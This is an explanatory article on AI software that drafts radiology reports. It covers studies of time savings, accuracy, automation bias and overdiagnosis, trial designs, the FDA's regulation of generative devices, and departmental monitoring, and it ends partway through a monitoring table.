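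Radiologists can also save time by checking less, so a time study should measure accuracy on the same exams. Huang and colleagues had radiologists review 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. In Hong's study, sensitivity for several conditions was higher with drafts, but for lung nodules it was 80% with drafts and 86.7% without. The highest specificity among the five radiologists was also lower with drafts, at 87.3% compared with 93.4% without.

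### When checking takes longer than writing

Whether a draft saves time depends on both the exam and the quality of the draft. The times below, in seconds, are invented for illustration and exclude the time the radiologist would spend on the images anyway.

| | Normal X-ray | Several findings, good draft | Several findings, poor draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the report without a draft | 10 | 90 | 90 |
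| Reading the draft and checking it | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Correcting the draft | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| Time saved | −5 | 45 | −15 |

The normal X-ray takes longer with a draft, even though the draft is perfect, because many radiologists can insert their own standard text for normal exams with one command, which is faster than reading someone else's sentences. If 100 exams included 70 normal ones, 20 with a good draft and 10 with a poor one, drafts would slow the radiologist down on 80 of them and still save 400 seconds in total. So drafts can save time on average even if radiologists are right to complain that they usually get in the way.

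A department in this position could offer drafts only for exams that the model classifies as abnormal, but radiologists might then take the absence of a draft as a sign that the exam is normal.

A draft can need heavy editing and still save time. At Northwestern, radiologists typically changed, added or deleted 31 words for every 100 in a chest draft and 63 for every 100 in other drafts, and they saved time on both. Many edits were probably quick, such as deleting a sentence or replacing it with a favorite phrase. Editing is slower when the radiologist has to return to the images, for example to search several hundred CT slices for a small nodule that the draft mentions but does not locate.

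Software that only flags findings is more likely to slow radiologists down, because it adds work without writing any of the report. Curtis Langlotz, the Stanford radiologist who advises Cognita, told Imaging Technology News that detection software can slow radiologists because they have to work out which detections are real. The Erasmus results may include an example, since reporting took 25% less time for specialist chest radiologists but 7.1% more for emergency exams. Emergency scans are often done to look for a blood clot or an injury, so small nodules may have distracted the radiologists, although the researchers may explain the result differently.

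The risk is greatest for chest X-rays, which experienced radiologists read very quickly. Kalra and colleagues, whose study AuntMinnie covered in *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*, argue that proof that AI does not slow radiologists down will matter more as software moves from detecting a handful of findings to comprehensive detection. Mosaic's study, which covered 50 conditions, is an example of that shift. In the earlier illustration, a specificity of 99% for each condition produced 500 false flags per 1,000 exams. If a radiologist needs 20 seconds to reject each flag, this adds an average of 10 seconds per exam. That would hardly matter for a 20-minute CT, but it is almost a third of the 34 seconds that Hong's radiologists spent on an X-ray.

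Correct additions also take time, because the radiologist has to confirm each one, decide whether it belongs in the report and sometimes call the clinician who requested the exam. A practice may therefore not get both the full 40% increase in findings and the full 27% or 31% gain in efficiency. Mosaic could settle this by reporting, for the same set of exams, how many of the additional findings radiologists kept and how long the radiologists took.

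## Whether radiologists and patients gain from the extra findings

An added finding helps a patient only if the model reports it, the radiologist keeps it in the signed report, a clinician acts on it, and the patient is better off as a result. Mosaic's 40% is evidence only about the first of these steps. The last column below is an invented illustration that starts from the earlier example, in which a model adds 400 findings and radiologists accept 70% of them.

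| What has to happen | Evidence that would show it | Findings left |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports a real finding | Comparison with original reports, plus expert review | 400 |
| The radiologist keeps it | Blinded review of signed reports written with and without drafts | 280 |
| A clinician acts on it | Records of later tests, referrals and treatment | 90 |
| The patient is better off | A randomized trial that follows patients | 20 |

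A drop in the last column can reflect good judgment. A radiologist may be right to delete an old rib fracture from a report, and a clinician may be right not to order tests for a frail 90-year-old.

Researchers often test a model's output without having a radiologist use it. *A Generalist Learner for Multifaceted Medical Image Interpretation* (Zhou, Adithan and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the journal NEJM AI two years later, described MedVersa, a Harvard-led model for X-rays, CT and skin images. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, MedVersa had an F1 score of 0.734, compared with an average of 0.610 for radiologists. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number between 0 and 1.) But MedVersa produced those results alone, so they can't show what a radiologist would do with its output.

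AI drafts can contain more false findings as well as more true ones. In a study covered by ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), thoracic radiologists judged 88.4% of AI-generated chest X-ray reports acceptable, compared with 89.2% of radiologists' reports. For abnormalities that called for referral, the AI reports were more sensitive but less specific. A radiologist who starts from such a draft has to separate the true findings from the false ones.

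### Aidoc's blinded review of 20,000 cases

Aidoc's November 2026 study of First Read, its own report-drafting AI, tests that step. First Read is investigational, though Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had granted it Breakthrough Device Designation for chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News, the preliminary study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Independent subspecialist radiologists graded the reports without knowing which ones had been written with First Read. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, a system American radiologists use to score each other's work.

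| | CT with First Read | CT without | Chest X-ray with First Read | Chest X-ray without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Significant discrepancies fell by 45% in CT reports and 31% in chest X-ray reports. That would mean 20 fewer per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports.

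A retrospective comparison like Mosaic's counts what a model could add to reports that radiologists wrote without it. Aidoc's reviewers instead graded reports that radiologists signed after seeing a draft. The discrepancy rate therefore falls when a radiologist accepts a correct addition, and rises when the radiologist accepts a false one or overlooks something because the draft didn't mention it. Unlike enhanced detection, the discrepancy rate could have shown that drafts made reports worse.

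The main uncertainty is how Aidoc decided which exams radiologists would read with First Read, which it does not appear to have explained. Suppose that drafts have no effect, and that 2% of reports on easy exams and 6% of reports on hard ones contain a significant discrepancy. If 90% of the exams read with drafts were easy, compared with 40% of those read without them, the discrepancy rates would be 2.4% and 4.4%, exactly Aidoc's figures for CT. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two groups would have to differ greatly in difficulty. Assigning exams to the two groups at random would rule out selection as an explanation.

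Peer review is also subjective. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed chest X-ray reports, and about 80% of the 369 corrections to the AI-generated ones came from one of them. With blinded reviewers, such disagreement affects both groups and is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one. A shared error is a bigger problem, because a plausible sentence that misled the first radiologist may also mislead reviewers who see the report before they form their own view of the images.

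The reports written without First Read do not seem unusually poor. *RadCLARE* gives an average daily error rate of 3% to 5% for radiology reports, and Aidoc's rates without First Read were 4.4% and 4.8%. The definitions differ, so this is only a rough check.

Smaller studies neither confirm nor contradict Aidoc's result. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists reported 20 cases with and without simulated drafts, some of which contained deliberate errors. They averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues found no difference in accuracy among the 800 Northwestern reports mentioned earlier. If half of those reports began as drafts, a fall from 4.8% to 3.3% would mean about 13 significant discrepancies instead of 19, a difference too small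 to detect.

Aidoc's figures also give good reason to ask how many of Mosaic's additional findings mattered. Suppose 1,000 CT reports contain 1,000 findings, so that a 40% gain adds 400. If reviewers see a significant discrepancy in only 44 of the reports, then most of the 400 additions must be either findings they consider unimportant or ones they also overlooked. The two companies studied different exams, so this comparison does not measure the performance of Mosaic's model.

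### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better. Kim, Schramm and colleagues measured it in Munich with nine radiologists and 20 MRI exams of the brain's arteries (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, 2025). In half of the exams, commercial software had marked at least one normal vessel as an aneurysm. Each radiologist read every exam with and without the software's marks, at least four weeks apart, and did not know the study's purpose.

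The table shows each group's results without the software, then with it. Each group's three radiologists rated the false marks a total of 30 times.

| | Less than a year or so of neuroradiology | Board-certified radiologists | Board-certified neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "certainly not present", of 30 | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Recommended a follow-up MRI, of 30 | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
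| Sensitivity, per aneurysm | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity, per patient | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |

The trainees gained the most from the software and were the most easily misled by it. With it they found every aneurysm, but they recommended 12 more MRIs for vessels that were normal. The two more experienced groups showed no significant change in how they rated the false marks. Kim and colleagues had first shown everyone five examples in which the software was right, and had told them to look at its marks before the original images, which encouraged them to trust it.

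A draft can also lead a radiologist to miss something. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers chose the errors, and 12 in 40 is a high rate, so a real product would probably mislead radiologists less often.

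*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested written AI output on 20 trainees, using 15 invented breast cases. Junior trainees chose the correct management for 92% of the malignant cases when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was right, and for 48% when it was wrong. Senior trainees scored 88% and 96% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases were text only, so the trainees could not check the AI against an image. Radiologists who edit drafts can, but may not check carefully when they are busy.

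Experience seems to protect radiologists from wrong suggestions, though not reliably. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did much worse when the suggestions were wrong, while the neuroradiologists in Munich were unaffected. The difference may be because a mammogram rating is a matter of degree, whereas a neuroradiologist can follow a vessel from slice to slice and see that it is normal.

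Radiologists do overrule AI in ordinary work, as they did in the pulmonary embolism study mentioned earlier. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that they agreed with the software on 97.8% of 32,501 CT exams at Northwell Health. But this agreement rate is weak evidence against automation bias, because any wrong result that a radiologist accepted also counts as agreement.

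### Radiologists and software miss different things

A model can add findings only if it detects some that radiologists miss. Two studies of brain aneurysms found large differences between what software and radiologists detected. In one, Reza Dashti of Stony Brook University and colleagues compared software with the original reports on 11,694 CT exams, according to AuntMinnie's *AANS*. Of the 524 exams with a confirmed aneurysm, the software detected 460 and the radiologists 372. The software found 150 that radiologists had missed, which would add 40% to the radiologists' total, but it missed 63 that they had reported.

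In the Northwell aneurysm study, Aidoc's model added 55 cases to the 140 that radiologists found. The design is useful because the study was prospective, according to Imaging Technology News, and the radiologists read all 3,856 exams in routine practice without access to the AI results. They therefore could not have copied the software's errors or relied on it to catch their own. They agreed with it on more than 96% of the exams. But the study cannot show how many of the 55 aneurysms, or of the software's roughly 46 false alarms, the radiologists would have accepted if they had seen the AI results.

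O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* that the software also helped more with inpatients and emergency patients than with outpatients. An average across all settings, like Mosaic's 40%, could hide a similar difference.

The errors differ partly because people often miss what they are not looking for. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83% failed to notice a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, that the researchers had inserted into the last scan. A model that checks every exam for the same 50 conditions may be less prone to this, although it has its own blind spots, such as findings that radiologists rarely write down.

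### Looking at the images before the draft

A radiologist who forms an opinion first may be harder to mislead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays, then saw the AI's diagnosis and a map of the image areas it was based on, and could change their answer. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

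If those averages held for any mix of right and wrong output, the AI would lower the whole group's accuracy only if it were wrong more than about 74% of the time, or 58% for students. But students became 3.4 points less accurate on X-rays that showed disease, where a wrong "normal" does the most harm.

The difference between right and wrong advice was therefore about 18 points in this study, compared with 37 to 60 points in the mammogram experiment, where the suggestion was shown from the start. The smaller difference is encouraging, but the tasks and the people also differed. A proper test would randomly assign the same radiologists to see the draft before or after their first look.

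Reading an image before seeing the AI's output does not fully protect radiologists from its mistakes. Hong's radiologists seem to have read each X-ray unaided before they saw the draft, but their sensitivity for lung nodules was still lower with drafts. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and then reconsidered. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A draft that agrees with a radiologist's mistake could therefore make the radiologist more confident in it.

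Showing the draft later also saves less time. As a compromise, the radiologist could dictate the important findings first, and the software could then show only the points where its draft differs. The radiologist would form an independent opinion and still see the additions. The software would write less of the report, though, so a department would need to measure both accuracy and time.

### What clinicians do with an added finding

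Once a finding is in the signed report, the clinician who requested the exam has to decide whether it matters, but the patient may read it first. Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026) cites research in which patients viewed nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the exam did. Someone who reads about a 4 mm lung nodule without any explanation may worry about cancer for days, even if the doctor would have quickly dismissed it.

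Many of the extra findings will not call for any action. In a test described in *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports and intended them all to be clinically significant, but radiologists graded 71% of the invented findings insignificant. If real additions were insignificant just as often, a 40% gain would include about 12 significant findings for every 100 findings in the original reports. Mosaic would have to measure its own rate, because planted errors may not resemble a model's real additions.

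Clinicians may also act when they shouldn't. Two of the radiologists in Munich said they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm the software had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. Another said such results unsettle the doctors who request exams, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with the software. If the software's output stays in the record, a false finding can therefore lead to tests even after a radiologist has recognized it as false.

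To measure this step, a hospital could take a random sample of the additions that radiologists kept and record whether each patient had a repeat scan, a biopsy, a new drug, an operation or none of these over the next few months. It would also need to track similar patients whose radiologists had no draft, because some patients would have had the same tests anyway.

### Incidental findings and overdiagnosis

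An incidental finding is unrelated to the reason for the exam, such as a brain aneurysm found on a scan for dizziness. Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have harmed the patient. It differs from a false alarm because the condition is real, and a biopsy or better scan will confirm it. Expert review therefore cannot identify overdiagnosis, and neither can any other reference standard that checks only whether a finding is present.

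Brain aneurysms, for example, have a prevalence of about 2%, according to Kim and colleagues, and many never cause symptoms. But a burst aneurysm is an emergency, with a mortality rate as high as 40%, according to Health Imaging's *AI system to help neuroradiologists detect brain aneurysms has ‘major’ potential*. An operation can prevent a rupture but can also cause a stroke or bleeding, so doctors often monitor a small aneurysm instead of treating it.

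Suppose that a model finds 100 more small aneurysms, that five of them would rupture within ten years, and that 5% of operations cause serious harm.

| What doctors do | Ruptures prevented | Patients seriously harmed by treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat all 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Treat the 20 most dangerous, which include 3 of the 5 | 3 | 1 |

The model contributes the same in every row, so whether patients gain depends on how well doctors can tell the dangerous aneurysms from the rest. Even in the last row, 80 people live knowing they have an aneurysm, and many of them will have repeated scans.

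Survival after diagnosis can rise even when extra findings don't help patients. If a model finds a patient's cancer at age 65 instead of 67, and the patient dies at 70 either way, survival after diagnosis rises from three years to five. Overdiagnosis raises average survival further by adding people whose cancer would never have killed them. A study of patient benefit therefore has to count deaths or serious illness among everyone scanned, not only among those with a diagnosis.

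### The harm from missed findings

Overdiagnosis is mainly a problem for slow or harmless conditions in people without symptoms, but many CT and X-ray exams are for people who are already ill or injured. A collapsed lung, a clot in the lungs or a broken hip can be treated effectively, and a delay of hours or days can matter. According to O'Sullivan's account of the aneurysm study, the software helped most with emergency patients and inpatients.

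Harmful errors are also common enough to matter in large departments. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* gives error rates as high as 15% to 20% for radiology reports in busy Chinese hospitals, and says that 3% to 5% of those errors risk a delayed diagnosis or harm to the patient. At those rates, a department that produces 10,000 reports a day would have 45 to 100 with such an error. Not all of these errors are missed findings, and drafts would catch only some of those that are.

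Supporters of drafts can also argue that missing things at random is a bad way to prevent overdiagnosis. A radiologist who overlooks a nodule has not judged whether it matters, and the patient never gets a say. It would be better to find nodules and have clear rules about which to ignore. This is a good argument if clinicians follow the rules, but the comments from Munich suggest that some would order the test anyway.

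The evidence needed to show a benefit therefore depends on the condition. For a collapsed lung, evidence that radiologists keep the added findings would be fairly convincing by itself, because treatment usually follows quickly. Claims of benefit for small aneurysms, lung nodules and slow-growing cancers need evidence from patients.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening has produced that kind of evidence. In their editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) explain that some European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, which improves detection but doubles the work. They also describe a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 exams, which projected that AI could cut the reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Such projections rely on assumptions about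 how radiologists would behave once the AI was in use, behavior that a trial can observe.

MASAI, the Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

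Interval cancers are valuable evidence because they are discovered whether or not a radiologist or a model noticed anything on the image, so they include cancers that both missed.

The detection rates given earlier, 6.4 and 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, allow an estimate of the number of interval cancers. If the 6.4 detected in the AI group were 80.5% of the total, that group had about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The same calculation gives about 1.8 for the other group. With 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 and 94 interval cancers, and a difference of 12 could easily be due to chance. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

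The estimate also bears on overdiagnosis. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Without AI, the remaining 1.2 would have been found at a later screening, later still, or never. The next rounds of screening can help show which. If the AI group then has fewer new cancers than the other group, AI had found them early; otherwise, some were probably overdiagnosed. The higher sensitivity can't show whether this happened, because an overdiagnosed cancer raises it as much as a deadly one.

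The trial's figures can't be applied to Mosaic. The trial concerned one disease in women without symptoms, with an established path from a suspicious mammogram to a biopsy, and its AI did not draft reports. A study of Mosaic could still use the same design.

### A trial of draft reports

In a simple version, the model would draft a report for every exam, and the software would show radiologists the draft for a random half and hide it for the rest. The random split would keep the mix of patients similar, and the same radiologists would read both halves, so the readers' skill would be the same. Comparing the hidden drafts with the radiologists' own reports would show which findings they leave out when they work alone. However, radiologists might learn from the drafts they see and report more on the other exams, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is.

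Randomizing whole departments avoids this. Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials, describes an aneurysm trial with a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start using AI one after another in random order. The trial began in October 2025 and is due to finish in August 2029, and its main outcome is the detection rate. The researchers will have to allow for anything else that changes over time, and they need more patients because exams from the same department tend to resemble each other.

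Radiologists who know they are using AI may read exams differently. Jinling Hospital's *IDEAL Study*, a blinded randomized trial in China, deals with this by comparing real aneurysm software with a sham version, and it measures patients' outcomes as well as their diagnoses. A sham draft report would be harder to justify, because a deliberately bad draft could mislead the radiologist. A trial of draft reports could instead withhold from the people judging outcomes which patients' exams were read with a draft.

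The main outcome should be a condition discovered after a report that didn't mention it, similar to an interval cancer. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Condition | Evidence of a harmful miss | Evidence of needless follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Emergency treatment within 7 days | Repeat X-ray or chest drain with no collapse present |
| Hip fracture | Diagnosis within 30 days, after a report of no fracture | CT or MRI that shows no fracture |
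| Lung cancer | Diagnosis within 2 years, after a report with no suspicious nodule | Biopsy of a harmless nodule, and any complications |

The trial would need to be large, but it would be feasible. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 exams lead to such a late diagnosis and that drafts prevent a quarter of these late diagnoses. A trial that randomized individual exams would need about 220,000 exams for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, slightly fewer than Mosaic included in its November study. If drafts prevented only 12%, the trial would need about a million. Radiology Partners' network performs about 150,000 imaging studies a day, so it could reach either number within weeks even if only some exams qualified.

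Following the patients would take longer and cost more. If a radiologist misses a fracture, the patient may go to a different hospital next time, so the researchers would need insurance claims or records from outside the network. They would need at least two years for lung cancer, but results for collapsed lungs and fractures could be ready within months.

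## Legal status, clinical use and monitoring

American hospitals cannot yet buy the drafting software behind Mosaic's figures. The FDA has granted Cognita's chest X-ray model a Breakthrough Device Designation, but a company also needs FDA marketing authorization to sell such a product.

### What the designation gives Cognita

The Breakthrough program is for devices that may improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reports that companies in the program get more regular contact with the FDA, flexible trial design where appropriate, and priority review. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that the designation shortens each development cycle from months to weeks.

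Cognita still has to show that the model is safe and effective. In a footnote to its March announcement, Mosaic Clinical Technologies called the model an investigational device that US law limits to investigational use.

The designation is not an endorsement of Mosaic's results either. The FDA granted it months before the 237,000-exam study came out, and the agency does not usually explain, even to the company, why a device qualified. The designation also covers only chest X-rays. Cognita is developing models for CT and other types of X-ray, but does not seem to have announced a designation for them.

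Only 16% of devices with an FDA Breakthrough designation have received marketing authorization, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That would be about 200 of the nearly 1,300 products in the program. Companies are still developing many of the others, so the final share will probably be higher.

### Whether the FDA has cleared any drafting software

As of early December 2026, the FDA does not seem to have cleared Cognita's model or any other generative model that drafts a full report from images. In MedTech Dive's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI*, which was online by 10 September, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department said the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. At the end of November, Aidoc and Harrison.ai still described their drafting software as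 investigational.

The FDA has cleared some narrower products. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc's AI, which follows up with patients between visits. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, counts this in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as a clearance for a language model working under a clinician's supervision. But Innolitics also describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, which may be why the department does not count it as generative AI. In July 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's software for automating the detection, characterization and reporting of lesions on breast ultrasound, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance* (2026).

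A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise cleared AI with automated reporting, even if its product covers only one organ. A buyer should look up the clearance and check whether the intended use includes drafting a full report from the relevant type of exam.

DeepHealth used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Cognita may have no suitable device to compare its model with. In that case, the usual alternative for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device is a De Novo request, in which the FDA judges the device on its own evidence. Other companies can then use that device as their comparison.

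### Cognita, Aidoc and Harrison.ai compared

| | Cognita CXR | Aidoc First Read | Harrison.ai draft reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation announced | March 2026 | 25 June 2026 | End of November 2026 |
| What the software uses | Chest X-rays | Chest X-rays | Current and earlier images, clinical history, earlier reports |
| What the designation covers | "Multiple critical indications" | Four life-threatening findings | Not specified |
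| Results in the announcement | Detection "up to 16% - 65%" higher for certain findings, efficiency up 18% | None for First Read | Reporting time down 49%, 63% of missed abnormalities present in the draft |
| Status | Investigational | Investigational | Investigational |

First Read analyzes chest X-rays broadly, but Aidoc states in a footnote that the designation covers only four findings. A draft can therefore mention many conditions outside the designation. The same is probably true of Cognita's model, since its designation is also for particular indications.

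Harrison.ai's 63% is the share of abnormalities in the draft among those an unaided radiologist missed, averaged over 14 types of finding. It is not comparable with Mosaic's 40%, which is an increase in total findings. If radiologists missed 20 of every 100 abnormalities, a draft with 63% of those would add about 13 to the 80 they reported, an increase of 16%. They would have to miss 39 of every 100 for the increase to reach 40%. The 49% time saving comes from a pilot reader study, and reader studies of other models have found larger savings than studies in patient care.

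Both companies have clearances for other products. The FDA has cleared two of Harrison.ai's four breakthrough-designated devices. Both must be CT tools, because *Harrison.ai Redefines CT Imaging AI with Three FDA Breakthrough Designations* (2025) describes the first three designations as covering CT. Aidoc built First Read on the same architecture as its cleared abdominal CT software. These clearances show that the companies can get a device through review, but they do not cover the drafting software. The FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not just the underlying model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

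### Mosaic Reporting and Mosaic Drafting

Mosaic Clinical Technologies sells one reporting product to hospitals, Mosaic Reporting. The company launched it commercially in June 2026, after radiologists at affiliated practices had begun using it in spring 2025. It is easy to confuse with Mosaic Drafting because both rely on Cognita's models.

| | Mosaic Reporting | Mosaic Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The radiologist's speech | The images |
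| Who or what first identifies the findings | The radiologist | The model |
| Output | A structured report, built as the radiologist dictates | A draft report for the radiologist to check |
| Reported use | More than 100,000 reports a day | No daily figure published |
| Legal position | On sale | Needs FDA authorization before sale |

Mosaic Reporting picks out findings from the radiologist's dictation, places them in the right sections and accepts spoken edits. Mosaic can probably sell it without FDA clearance because it organizes the radiologist's own findings. MedTech Dive reports that many companies are focusing on administrative tools that do not trigger medical device rules. Such software can still cause harm, for example by dropping the "no" from "no fracture".

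Other products fall between the two. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes Presto, which HOPPR put on sale in June 2026. It takes findings from AI models that a practice has chosen and puts them into the radiologist's template. Presto writes a draft, but other software reads the images. A buyer can classify most products by asking what the software would write if the radiologist said nothing, and which model would supply the findings.

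### How radiologists can already use drafts with patients

Radiologists can use uncleared software on real exams as part of research. Palmer reported in June that Radiology Partners practices and Aidoc customers were using drafting tools in studies approved by institutional review boards, committees that protect research participants. Mosaic's efficiency figures are probably based on drafts from such studies, but the company does not seem to have confirmed this.

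Eight million reports is about 15% of the imaging studies that Radiology Partners' network performs in a year, although the total may include comparison reports written without drafts. At that scale, the results should reflect routine practice better than those of a small reader study, but they still come from practices with close ties to the developer.

Under US rules, a device study needs only a review board's approval if the device poses no significant risk to patients. Otherwise the FDA must approve the study too. It is unclear which arrangement applied to Mosaic's drafts, or whether patients gave consent.

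A hospital outside the network may be able to join a study even though it cannot buy the product. It should read the protocol and find out what patients will be told, which version of the model it will receive, and who is liable if an error harms someone. It can also choose which departments to start in. Hartford HealthCare, an Aidoc customer, planned to try First Read in emergency departments and intensive care units, partly because clinicians there are used to looking at X-rays themselves.

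### Why general drafting software is hard to review

Software that flags only brain bleeds gives a single yes-or-no answer, but a draft report can mention thousands of findings and describe where each one is, how severe it is and whether it has changed. Suppose a model covers 50 conditions, each of which can be on the left or right, mild, moderate or severe, and new, worse or unchanged, for a total of 900 combinations. Testing 100 examples of each would take 90,000 examples, and some combinations would be too rare to find. Blankemeier told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible".

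Hong, who led the study that found a 42% time saving and has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that the models are generally weak at measuring and locating findings. The overall quality of a draft is also partly a matter of opinion, because two good radiologists can write different reports about the same exam.

Generative models can also produce different text when run again on the same exam, and developers keep changing them. Cognita trains its models with continuous feedback from radiologists, so the version a hospital eventually buys may not be the one that produced the November results. Mosaic could run a new version on the same 237,000 exams fairly cheaply, but having experts review the findings that differ between versions would be expensive.

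### What the FDA has proposed

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on these problems in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and its comment period closed on 19 October. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

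The paper outlines a way to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of an error could be. Software that drafts reports would probably rank low to middling for independence, because it only gives information to a radiologist, and high for consequences, because a missed collapsed lung can kill. According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge how far an output directs someone's actions by its substance, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not change that judgment. A label requiring a radiologist's review may likewise matter little if radiologists accept nearly every draft.

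The FDA suggests evaluating a device much as doctors are evaluated. A company would first run standard tests of the device's clinical knowledge, measurement, consistency, performance in different patient groups, and whether it expresses uncertainty. The company would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways.

| Method | What it could mean for draft reports |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the model on old exams, as Mosaic probably did |
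| Shadow deployment | Draft reports for live exams without showing them to anyone treating the patients |
| Standardized patient interactions | Little use here, because the method relies on actors playing patients |
| Clinician adjudication | Have radiologists grade reports from real cases, as in Aidoc's study |
| Prospective study | Plan the study in advance and follow exams read with drafts, ideally in a randomized trial |

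Shadow deployment would be a sensible next step for any condition for which Mosaic has only retrospective results. The exams would be current and the model would not influence the radiologist's report, but shadow deployment could not show how radiologists use the drafts.

The paper also says that independent experts should grade the results, even when the "expert" is a language model. Cognita is developing an FDA-funded panel of language-model judges, which would not be independent when grading Cognita's own drafts.

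The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch problems that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy and stands to gain from the work, but its argument is sound, though incomplete. Patients may be exposed to errors that a larger study would have caught, and monitoring protects them only if someone is responsible for it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

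The FDA may also be slow to adopt the idea. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that the agency has allowed for a similar exchange in other guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She adds that current quality rules require new tests after a design change, but a generative model's performance can drift without one. A new scanner or a different mix of patients could cause this drift.

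The FDA is considering requirements for planned updates that range from keeping internal records to getting its authorization first, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One possibility is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company's initial application describes certain future changes and how it will test them. The company can then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan might let Cognita retrain its model on more chest X-rays but not add a new type of exam.

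### Monitoring drafts in four phases

A department cannot leave all of this to the FDA, because performance depends on its own scanners, patients and radiologists. In her December interview with Hall, Kottler divided the work into four phases: validate the model, study how people use it, monitor it continuously, and intervene and reassess. The measures and responses below are suggestions for applying these phases to draft reports.

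| Phase | What to measure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate | Missed and false findings for each condition, on local exams | Much worse results than the vendor's, or poor results on one scanner | Withhold drafts for the affected exams |
| Study use | Time spent on the images, edits, correct additions deleted, false findings kept | Radiologists sign long CT reports almost at once | Retrain users, or show the draft after a first look |
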